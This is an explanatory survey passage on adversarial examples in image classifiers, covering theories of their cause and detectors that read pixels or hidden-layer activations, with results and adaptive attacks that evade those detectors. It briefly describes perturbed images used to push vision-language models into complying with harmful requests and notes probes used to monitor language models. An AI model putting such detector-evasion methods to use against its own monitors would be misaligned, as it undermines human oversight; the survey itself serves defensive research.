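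In the random version, the new network could have learned from robust features, because a perturbation might slightly change those as well. A stricter version gave every image in an original class the same wrong label, as if every dog were labelled "cat". Visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would fail on ordinary images. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained information that holds for real images of the target class.

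The experiment also provides an explanation for transfer. Networks trained on similar data will pick up similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that changes those features will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. Five designs is a small sample, but neither the pockets explanation nor the tilting explanation had led anyone to predict this pattern.

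Non-robust features are enough to produce adversarial examples, but they aren't the only source. Ilyas and colleagues cite work in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that look like plain errors, because they don't transfer and a network can't learn to classify normal images from them.

It is also unclear whether such features belong to the world or are artefacts of how people make and process images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) examines this question philosophically. It also discusses experiments in which people, shown images from two methods of making adversarial examples, agreed with the machine's label at rates well above chance. The distinction between what networks use and what people can see may be less sharp than the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

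This account offers much less hope for detection than tilting does. In the example with two measurements, the attacked input has a second measurement of −0.1, which is not abnormal because it is exactly the average for the other class. The only remaining sign of the attack is a conflict between the two measurements, and it is mild because a first measurement of +1 is only two standard deviations from the average of the class that the classifier now predicts. A detector would have to recognize that the robust evidence indicates one class and the non-robust evidence another, so it would need a way to assess the robust evidence separately.

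### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store features. Both assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which fits the first result of Szegedy and colleagues. A layer with $d$ activations has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, a common ImageNet network, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, so the class directions can't all be at right angles.

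The price of overlap is interference. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, and let $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$ be the activations. A later layer that reads feature $j$ then obtains

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

In an ordinary image most features are absent, so the sum on the right is small. An attacker can choose the terms so that they all have the same sign and add up. If 200 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.03, feature $j$ appears to rise by 0.6, although nothing in the image corresponds to it. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels.

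In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is rarely present, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Conversely, training on adversarial inputs reduced superposition, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference on average as the adversarially trained ones.

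Gorton and Lewis could not control or directly measure superposition in a full-sized network, so they compared versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of robustness, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions better, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. But the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues would lead us to expect the same result, because a network that has learned to ignore non-robust features has fewer features to store.

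Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each class has its own inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$, the most efficient perturbation for turning $j$ into $k$ is

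$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

If the class directions were at right angles, this would change only the inputs that belong to $j$ and $k$, which are real evidence about the two classes. When the directions overlap, inputs that belong to other classes also shift the scores, so the network's answer can change even though the correct answer hasn't.

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations scored 0. The match is weak evidence for superposition, because for a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and a gradient attack should find it with or without superposition. The transfer result is stronger evidence, since the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as separately trained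 networks came to arrange their features more alike. Correlations in the training data shape this arrangement, which would explain why networks trained on similar data share adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, most of which they had built with a narrow layer to force superposition. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and present it as an addition to the earlier explanations. That is a safer reading than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause. A network can mix up its features through interference even if some of them are the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

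If interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, a detector trained on a network's activations might learn to recognise them. An ordinary image activates a few features, while an attack on overlapping features has to activate many, in combinations that natural images don't produce. Gorton and Lewis saw this difference in their small networks. But in the networks they had trained on adversarial inputs, clean and attacked inputs activated similarly few features, so the difference that such a detector would need had largely disappeared.

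## Detectors that read the image itself

The first defences tried to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training set. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, which makes the second network's gradients less useful to an attacker. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) objected in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that both methods only make it harder to find adversarial examples with existing attacks, so each new attack requires a new defence.

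Detection looked easier than robust classification because a detector only has to decide whether an image is adversarial, while a robust classifier has to pick the right class among 10 or 1,000. A detector that reads only pixels can also screen images for a classifier already in use, whatever its design, without retraining it. But a flagged image gets no label, so the system needs some other way to handle it.

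### A separate classifier for adversarial images

The simplest design treats detection as another image-classification task. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained an ordinary classifier and used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial versions of its training images. They then trained a second network on both the clean and adversarial images to classify an image as one or the other. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), this network correctly classified at least 99% of clean test images and practically all adversarial ones.

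Gong and colleagues then attacked the detector itself. It still flagged every adversarial image they perturbed a second time to pass as clean, but it also wrongly flagged at least 99% of the clean images they perturbed. They did not think these false alarms mattered, because the detector's purpose is to block adversarial images. But the false alarms show that a small perturbation can reverse the detector's decision, at least for clean images, and an attacker could use this to get legitimate images rejected. The adversarial images may have remained detectable because Gong and colleagues used fast gradient methods again, and each such step adds another pattern of the kind the detector had learned to flag. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack and evaded this detector every time.

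The detector also depended heavily on the size of the perturbations in its training set. Gong and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 images with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and tested it at other sizes:

| $\epsilon$ in the test images | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

A real attacker has good reason to use small perturbations. In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison, the strong $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 needed an average distortion of 0.013 or 0.014, between the size this detector caught and the size it missed.

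Detectors also failed when the attack method changed. A detector trained on fast-gradient images did badly on images from the saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot, and the reverse was also true. Training on both restored accuracy to above 99% on each. Gong and colleagues compare the failure to training a network on CIFAR-10 and testing it on SVHN. Each detector had learned to recognize the output of one method, and the experiments give no evidence that it had learned anything common to all adversarial images.

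### An extra class in the classifier

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier by adding one more output. They first trained a network on clean images and made adversarial examples for it. They then trained a new network on both kinds of image, keeping the usual labels for clean images and labeling every adversarial image "outlier". Two-thirds of each training batch was clean. For MNIST, the new network has eleven outputs, one for each of the ten digits and one for outliers. The attacker succeeds only if the network classifies an adversarial image as the wrong digit, and fails if the network flags the image or gives the correct digit.

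Grosse and colleagues tested the networks on new adversarial examples that they had computed from the new networks' own gradients. The results on MNIST were:

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Flagged | Correct digit | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.275$ | Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.275$ | Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
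| Saliency map | Saliency map | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 77.16% | 2.04% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.4$ | 98.45% | 0.22% | 1.33% |
| Fast gradient, $\epsilon = 0.275$ | Saliency map | 9.63% | 0% | 90.37% |

The attacks' different goals probably explain part of the gap between them. The fast gradient method only moves the image away from its correct label, and the outlier class meets that goal as well as a wrong digit does. Grosse and colleagues aimed the saliency-map attack at the most likely wrong digit, which required avoiding the outlier class, and it succeeded about one time in six. Training on saliency-map images also protected well against large fast-gradient perturbations, contrary to what Gong and colleagues found. In both papers, training on fast-gradient images gave almost no protection against the saliency-map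 attack.

Adding the extra class lowered the network's accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The network put about 0.5% of clean digits in the outlier class. At that rate, if 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in six would be genuine.

The results were mixed outside images. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features, the fast gradient method fooled the network about 92% of the time both before and after the change. The saliency-map attack also still worked, but it had to alter an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues' claim that their method forces attackers to make 150% more changes is based on this increase, but 5.8 is still a small share of the 955 features.

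Attackers without access to the network did worse. Grosse and colleagues trained a substitute network on the same data, made adversarial images against it, and passed them to the defended network. When the substitute had no outlier class, the defended network flagged 97% of saliency-map images, compared with 84% in the direct attack. This is unsurprising, because the defended network had learned from adversarial examples made for the same kind of undefended network. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who copies the defence and uses a better method. In Carlini and Wagner's re-test, such an attacker succeeded 98% of the time.

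### Must adversarial images come from a different distribution?

Grosse and colleagues gave a general reason to expect detection to work. Each class has a real distribution of images, and a classifier learns only an approximation of it from limited training data. An adversarial example still belongs to its original class, so it is consistent with the real distribution. If adversarial examples also followed the learned distribution, the classifier would label them correctly. Because it mislabels them, they must follow a different distribution. A consistent statistical test, which finds any difference given enough data, should then be able to tell a set of adversarial images from a set of clean ones.

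To check this, Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of images by how similar their members are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are images from the first set, and $y$ and $y'$ are images from the second. The kernel $k$ measures similarity. The paper used a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If both sets come from one distribution, an image resembles members of the other set as much as members of its own, and the three terms cancel. They never cancel exactly in a finite sample, so the test redraws the two sets at random from the available images 10,000 times to measure how large the MMD gets by chance. The test detects a difference if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the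 redrawn values.

The test needs a reference set of clean images but no labels or training, and it gives one result for a whole batch. Grosse and colleagues called a batch size sufficient only if the test detected the difference between adversarial and clean images in all 200 repetitions. For MNIST digits altered to fool a neural network, 50 images were enough with the fast gradient method at $\epsilon = 0.275$, and 100 with the saliency-map attack. The test found no difference in about 95% of clean batches, as expected.

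These results support the claim that the outputs of two particular attacks differ statistically from clean digits. The general argument is weaker. It would apply equally to clean digits that a network mislabels, since these also fail to follow the distribution it has learned. The argument therefore separates inputs that the classifier gets wrong from inputs that it gets right, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. It also concerns the learned distribution, whereas the test compares images with other images.

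The MMD tracks attacks only loosely. It was 0.105 between unmodified training and test digits, and rose to 0.603 for the fast gradient method but only to 0.14 for the saliency-map attack. Harmless changes raised it more than some attacks did, to 0.306 for mirror-image digits and 1.021 for blurred ones. An attack on a decision tree, which classifies digits through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, changed about one pixel per digit and gave an MMD of 0.1, slightly below the value for clean digits. The test did not detect this attack even with 500 adversarial examples.

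A real difference between the distributions of clean and adversarial images may still be useless for judging single images. Suppose a score averages 0 for clean images and 0.5 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. At a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold for a single image is 1.64, and only 13% of adversarial images exceed it. The average score of 50 images has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the same false positive rate allows a threshold of 0.23, which about 97% of fully adversarial batches exceed. If just 5 of the 50 images are adversarial, the detection rate falls to about 10%, not much higher than the 5% false positive rate.

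Grosse and colleagues knew that the test cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial, which is why they added the outlier class. They also found that it detected less as they mixed in more clean images. They still maintained that in theory no attacker can mislead the test, because adversarial examples necessarily deviate from the expected distribution. But the attacker determines the adversarial distribution by choosing which images to submit, and an attacker who knows which statistic the defender measures can look for adversarial examples that barely change it. Carlini and Wagner got past the test in batches of 100 digits with their standard attack, which did not target the statistic.

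In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the pixel test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and confirmed that it fails. They gave three reasons: a Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of whether two images are alike, nobody had tuned its width $\sigma$, and the test assumes independent images, although an attacker may submit several versions of one picture. Their improved test compares activations from a late layer of a classifier and detected all six attacks far better in sets of 500 images. So the distributions do differ on CIFAR-10, but the difference is hard to find in the pixels.

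Later tests in this line need fewer images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that also uses activations, measuring how widely they spread and how they respond to added noise. Against projected gradient descent at a limit of 4/255, it flagged every batch of 10 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, while the test of Gao and colleagues flagged 29%. It still flagged 82% of such batches against an attack that Zhou and colleagues designed to evade it. Mixing in clean images still weakens the test, which flagged only 35% of batches of 50 when four-fifths of the images were clean. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a harmless change in the incoming images can set it off, because it checks whether two distributions are equal.

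*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a tuned MMD to sort incoming images and sends the suspicious ones through a denoiser before classifying them. This returns to the original aim of labelling adversarial images correctly.

### Rarely used directions in pixel space

The supervised detectors above all learn from adversarial examples, so what they learn depends on the attack that produced those examples. A clean-only detector avoids this by learning only from ordinary images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built one using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in pixel space along which a set of images varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Clean images hardly vary along the last components.

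The method subtracts the average training image and computes the covariance matrix of the pixels, $C = U\Sigma U^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are the principal components, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances along them. Each new image $x$, with the same average subtracted, then becomes a list of coefficients:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\top}x$$

This step, called whitening, divides the image's coefficient on each component by the standard deviation of clean images' coefficients on that component. Clean images vary little along the late components, so even a small shift there changes the whitened coefficient a lot. The detector's score is the variance of only the late coefficients, from the 700th of 784 onward for MNIST and from the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A high score marks the image as adversarial. Tanay and Griffin's tilting explanation, in which attacks push images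 off the thin sheet that real images occupy, would be a reason to look in these directions.

The area under the ROC curve was 1.00 for the fast gradient method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For an iterative attack with smaller steps, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, every fast-gradient image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Such a large gap suggests a peculiarity of the dataset, and Carlini and Wagner found that the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black and that the last components measure little else. On CIFAR-10, their attack left no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

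Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector, which few designers did at the time. If clean images have an average score $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, they required the adversarial image's score $v$ to stay within $\sigma$ of $\mu$ by adding two terms to the attacker's loss:

$$-\log(\mu+\sigma-v)\;-\;\log(v-\mu+\sigma)$$

Both terms grow without limit as $v$ approaches the edge of the permitted range. Under this constraint the search found no adversarial examples on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of images. But one failed search does not mean that such images are rare. Carlini and Wagner later evaded the detector by changing only the early components.

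Hendrycks and Gimpel describe two other detectors in an appendix. One compares an MNIST digit with a reconstruction that a network makes partly from the classifier's logits, and it reached an area of 0.96. The other uses the classifier's output probabilities. An attacker could imitate normal probabilities 83% of the time, but only by raising the $L_2$ distortion from 0.43 to 1.38. Hendrycks and Gimpel expected future attacks to get past each of their detectors, so they proposed combining several, because an image that has to pass many tests at once may need changes that people can see.

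### Many statistics at once

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach but trains on adversarial examples. Its detector reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe the image's frequency spectrum, such as the share of energy in fine detail. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and in which directions, two measure edges and texture, and the last is an MMD score against a reference set of clean images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to label the image clean or adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The largest has about 30,000 parameters. The frequency and brightness statistics mattered most to the classification.

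When the training and test images came from the same attack, XGBoost was right at least 99.5% of the time. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues trained it on one of four sources (the fast gradient method, projected gradient descent, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures) and tested it on the others. Its accuracy ranged from 86.17% to 99.6%, while two earlier detectors averaged between 83% and 86% in the same comparison. XGBoost clearly improves on the detector of Gong and colleagues, which could fail completely when the attack changed.

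The worst case was the small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, which had an accuracy of 86.17% but an area under the ROC curve of 0.992. Its scores still ranked almost every adversarial image above almost every clean one, but the threshold it had learned from the first attack was wrong for the second. A defender would need examples of the new attack to correct the threshold, and those aren't available when an attack first appears.

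Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on images used to attack vision-language models, which take pictures and text together. The attacker pairs a perturbed picture with a harmful request to make the model more likely to comply. The detector was right 98.2% of the time with no limit on the perturbation, 94.8% at 64/255, 92.4% at 32/255 and 86.8% at 16/255. Smaller perturbations are harder to catch, as they were in 2017, and even 16/255 is twice the size at which Gong and colleagues' detector worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10.

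None of these three evaluations includes an adaptive attacker. Yang and colleagues offer two theorems instead. They write $\phi(x)$ for the 51 statistics of an image, and first prove that an attack moves $\phi$ at least as far as it moves two of those statistics, the high-frequency energy and the entropy of the brightness changes. This is true of any list of numbers and any two of its entries. If an attacker holds both statistics fixed, the theorem guarantees no movement at all.

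The second theorem is that a linear classifier can separate a clean image $x$ from its adversarial version $x'$ if their statistics differ enough. The proof uses the weights $w = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$ and places the boundary halfway between the two points. This works for any two different points, but the weights depend on the pair. A working detector needs one set of weights for all images and must classify $x'$ without access to $x$.

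An adaptive attack on FeatureLens looks feasible, though it would take some work. Most of the 51 statistics vary smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker could follow their gradients and add the detector's score to the loss. XGBoost's decision trees have no useful gradient, but the attacker could train a small neural network on the same statistics, attack that network, and rely on the attack transferring to XGBoost. High accuracy on images from attackers unaware of the detector does not show whether the resulting images would need visibly more distortion, so that would have to be tested.

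## Detectors trained on hidden-layer activations

An attacker alters an image's pixels to change what the classifier does with it. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2022) gives this as a reason to look for attacks in the model's behaviour. Several groups have done so by training detectors on the activations that an image produces inside the classifier. A small classifier of this kind, trained on a frozen network's activations, is called a probe. Researchers later used probes to monitor language models.

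### Why activations might show more than pixels

Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) point out in *RAID* that an attack that changes the label has to change the activations of the output layer, and therefore also those of earlier layers, on which the output depends. This change alone may not be enough for a detector to recognise the attack, because ordinary pictures of a cat and a dog also produce different activations. A detector can recognise an adversarial image only if it produces activations that ordinary pictures rarely produce.

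*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018) detects adversarial examples by how an image's activations change from layer to layer. An adversarial picture of a dog that the classifier labels "cat" still looks like a dog, so its activations in the first layers should resemble those of other dogs, but in the last layers they have to resemble those of cats. Katzir and Elovici labelled each image at every layer according to the clean training images with the most similar activations there, then measured how likely the resulting sequence of labels was. Sequences from adversarial images were much less likely than those from normal images, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.95 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

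Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, expect a conflict within a single layer as well. An attack that keeps its changes small will mostly alter the units that decide the label. Many other units have little influence on the label but still carry information about the true class, and the attack does not need to change them. Activations are therefore a natural place to look for the conflict between robust and fragile evidence that the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts.

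Li and Li (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, ran a principal component analysis on activations from the first fully connected layer of VGG, a standard ImageNet network, using 50,000 clean images and 4,000 adversarial ones. The two groups overlapped completely on the first two components. But the adversarial images varied less than the clean ones over the first 500 to 700 components and more over the last 1,000 to 1,500, and some lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average.

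Clean images also had more large logits, with an average of about one class above 20 per image, compared with 0.01 for adversarial images. The attack seemed to weaken the evidence for every class, but least for the target class. The output probabilities don't show this, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, two classes with logits of 25 and 20 get the same probabilities as two classes with logits of 10 and 5.

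Li and Li abandoned a detector that used the last components, even though it reached 99% accuracy, because those components contribute almost nothing to the image's classification. An attacker who knew of the detector could therefore restore them to normal and evade it while keeping the wrong label.

### A small network attached to a frozen classifier

Metzen and colleagues started with an ordinary 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They froze its weights and made one adversarial copy of each training image. Their detector is a small convolutional network that takes the activations of one of the classifier's layers as input and outputs a probability $p_{\text{adv}}$ that the image is adversarial. They trained it with the cross-entropy loss on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Since the classifier doesn't change, it labels clean images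 exactly as before, whereas the extra class that Grosse and colleagues added to their classifier reduced its accuracy somewhat.

Each detector was trained on a single attack, either the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method or DeepFool, with the last two in both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ versions. The perturbations were tiny. On the 0–255 pixel scale, the $L_\infty$ limits for the first two methods ran from 1 to 4 and the $L_2$ limits from 20 to 80. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an $L_2$ distortion of 80 changes each value by about 1.4.

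When the test images came from the same attack as the training images, the detector was over 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate on attacks that cut it below 10%. Larger perturbations fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect. For the same drop in classifier accuracy, the fast gradient sign method was the easiest attack to detect and DeepFool the hardest.

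These results were surprisingly good, given that nobody can see the changes. But a detector that is 90% accurate on both clean and adversarial images wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, which is far too many if attacks are rare.

Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger photographs, using ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes and the network VGG16. They had 10,000 training images but only 500 test images. Detection accuracy was at least 85% in every case except the $L_2$ iterative attack with a limit of 400, about one step per pixel value, where the detector did no better than chance. However, a detector trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on images from the weaker version. The weaker perturbations were therefore detectable, but their pattern was too faint for a detector to learn from scratch.

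On both datasets, detectors trained on small perturbations generally also worked on larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. Gong and colleagues' pixel detector had failed on small perturbations in the same way.

Detectors transferred unevenly between attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the ImageNet detectors, with training attacks in the columns and test attacks in the rows.

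| Tested on | FGSM | Iterative $L_\infty$ | Iterative $L_2$ | DeepFool $L_2$ | DeepFool $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Iterative $L_\infty$ | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Iterative $L_2$ | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool $L_2$ | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool $L_\infty$ | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

The detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack, while the one trained on the fast gradient sign method fell to 61% on the $L_2$ version of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, however, the detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly to the other attacks, and those trained on iterative attacks transferred fairly well to DeepFool. CIFAR-10 detectors trained on an iterative attack also worked against the fast gradient sign method, but training on the fast gradient sign method did not prepare them for iterative attacks.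 The best attack to train on therefore differed between the two datasets, so training on the strongest available attack is not always the best choice.

Metzen and colleagues explain their detector's success with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries. If an attack pushes images off the sheet of real images towards a nearby class boundary, a detector only has to pick up movement in a few directions. This works only if the attack produces consistent perturbations. Many different perturbations can fool a network, and an attack that varied irregularly among them would be hard to learn to detect. On this view, a detector transfers from one attack to another when both produce similar perturbations.

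*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* presents a classifier that uses statistics of hidden activations to tell several types of attack apart, with nearly 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This result supports the idea that each attack changes hidden activations in a distinctive way.

### An attack on the classifier and the detector together

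Metzen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. They gave the attacker the gradients of both networks and changed the basic iterative method so that each step serves two aims:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}(x_k,y)) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}(x_k,1))\big]\big\}$$

Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the true class $y$. The term $J_{\text{det}}(x_k,1)$ is the detector's loss when the correct label is "adversarial", so raising it lowers $p_{\text{adv}}$. The weight $\sigma$ runs from 0, where the attacker ignores the detector, to 1, where the attacker ignores the classifier.

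In the experiment, $\epsilon$ was 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.25. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the attack favours changes that help to fool both networks. A pixel value moves by the full 0.25 per step if the same change helps to fool both. If fooling them requires opposite changes, it moves by only 0.1, in the direction that fools the classifier.

At $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.4$ the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The test left out images that failed to fool the classifier, because an attacker who cares only about the detector can submit the clean image.

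Metzen and colleagues remedied this by training the detector against a changing attack. For each batch of training images, they perturbed each image with probability one half, using the current detector's gradients and a random value of $\sigma$. Training converged stably, and the resulting detector was more than 70% accurate at every value of $\sigma$.

The detector did much better than chance but is still weak. A detector that caught 60% of attacks and flagged 20% of clean images would get the same score. The same attack was used in training and testing, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle a better attack. When Carlini and Wagner re-tested the design, they fooled the classifier and the detector together.

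Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the retrained detector is harder to fool. There may be fewer images that fool both networks, or such images may have become too irregular for gradient methods to find. An attacker with a better search method could overcome the second obstacle.

### Simple statistics of each layer

Li and Li wanted a detector that needed less training data than a neural network. They used a few summary statistics of each layer instead of its full activations. A convolutional filter produces one activation for each position in the image, and for each filter they recorded the smallest and largest activations and the three quartiles. They also recorded the average size of the activations along each principal component, divided by the standard deviation for clean images.

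The detector is a cascade, a design borrowed from face detection. The first stage is a linear support vector machine that uses statistics from the first convolutional layer. It clears the images that are most obviously clean and passes the rest to the second stage, which adds statistics from the second layer, and so on. An image counts as adversarial only if every stage passes it on. If stage $i$ passes on a share $t_i$ of the adversarial images that reach it and a share $f_i$ of the clean ones, the overall rates are

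$$T = \prod_i t_i, \qquad F = \prod_i f_i$$

Li and Li set the threshold at each stage to keep 98% of adversarial images for VGG-16 and 97% for AlexNet. They used nine layers in VGG-16, which leaves 83% of adversarial images after the last stage. If each stage also cleared 40% of the remaining clean images, only 1% of clean images would reach the end.

The data were ImageNet pictures and adversarial examples made with the original L-BFGS method of Szegedy and colleagues. The training set had 2,000 adversarial examples, and the test set had 2,000 adversarial examples and 5,000 clean images. Average accuracy was 90.7% for VGG-16 and 83.4% for AlexNet. If the accuracy covers all 7,000 test images, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 71%.

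The cascade also detected images made by an evolutionary algorithm, which showed nothing recognisable but were confidently classified by AlexNet. Its accuracy on these images was 97.3%, although it had not been trained on any of them. This task is easier than it sounds because the evolved images look nothing like photographs, and their statistics are far from normal even in the first layer.

In the clean and L-BFGS images, by contrast, the adversarial images differed mainly in having less extreme activations, as if the perturbation muted the filters' response to the original picture. Li and Li therefore tried to undo the perturbation by blurring flagged images, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. The true class was then among the network's five most likely answers 73.0% of the time, compared with almost 0% before blurring and 86.5% for the unaltered originals.

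An attacker can use gradients against Li and Li's statistics, which Li and Li had thought would be hard to attack because gradients could not be used. A maximum has a usable gradient with respect to the activation that attains it, which is how networks with max-pooling layers can be trained, and quartiles behave similarly. Only the yes-or-no decisions between stages block the gradient, and an attacker can replace those with smooth approximations. Carlini and Wagner's re-test found that the design failed even against attackers who did not know about the detector.

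### Which layers to read

Metzen and colleagues attached their CIFAR-10 detector at several depths. For the fast gradient sign and iterative attacks, a middle layer worked best, where the network had computed fairly abstract features but still kept full spatial resolution. For DeepFool, the deepest position they report worked best.

Li and Li trained a separate detector on each convolutional layer. For AlexNet, accuracy rose steadily from 57.5% at the first layer to 79.0% at the fifth. For VGG-16, accuracy was 72.1% at the first layer, peaked at 84.1% at the second, and stayed between 71% and 75% from the fifth to the ninth. The AlexNet results fit Katzir and Elovici's expectation that adversarial images look normal in early layers and diverge in later ones, but the VGG-16 results don't.

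The best depth therefore depends on both the network and the attack. The first layer, which is closest to the pixels, was never the best in Li and Li's tests. This modestly supports the idea that activations carry a clearer signal than pixels, and it agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a statistical test works on late activations while the same kind of test fails on pixels. The cascades outperformed the best single layer by about 4 percentage points for AlexNet and 7 for VGG-16, so different layers must hold partly different evidence.

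A network's late activations seem to look different whenever it is wrong, whatever the cause, so a detector trained on them may not be responding specifically to tampering. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a single linear classifier on the last hidden layer and the output probabilities to recognise four kinds of problem input: adversarial images, corrupted images, images of unfamiliar classes, and ordinary images that the network had misclassified. The area under the ROC curve for all four together was 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet. Such a detector is useful for rejecting all unreliable answers, but Gorbett and Blanchard expect an attacker who targets the last hidden layer to defeat it.

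A detector could use activations from every layer if the useful depth varies. In *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues tracked an image's activations through the 16 main blocks of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet network. For each block, they computed a reference point for each of the 1,000 classes, such as the average activations of that class's training images. They then measured the image's distance to each point. This gives a sequence of 16 lists of 1,000 distances, which shows which classes the image is close to at each block. An LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, uses this sequence to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

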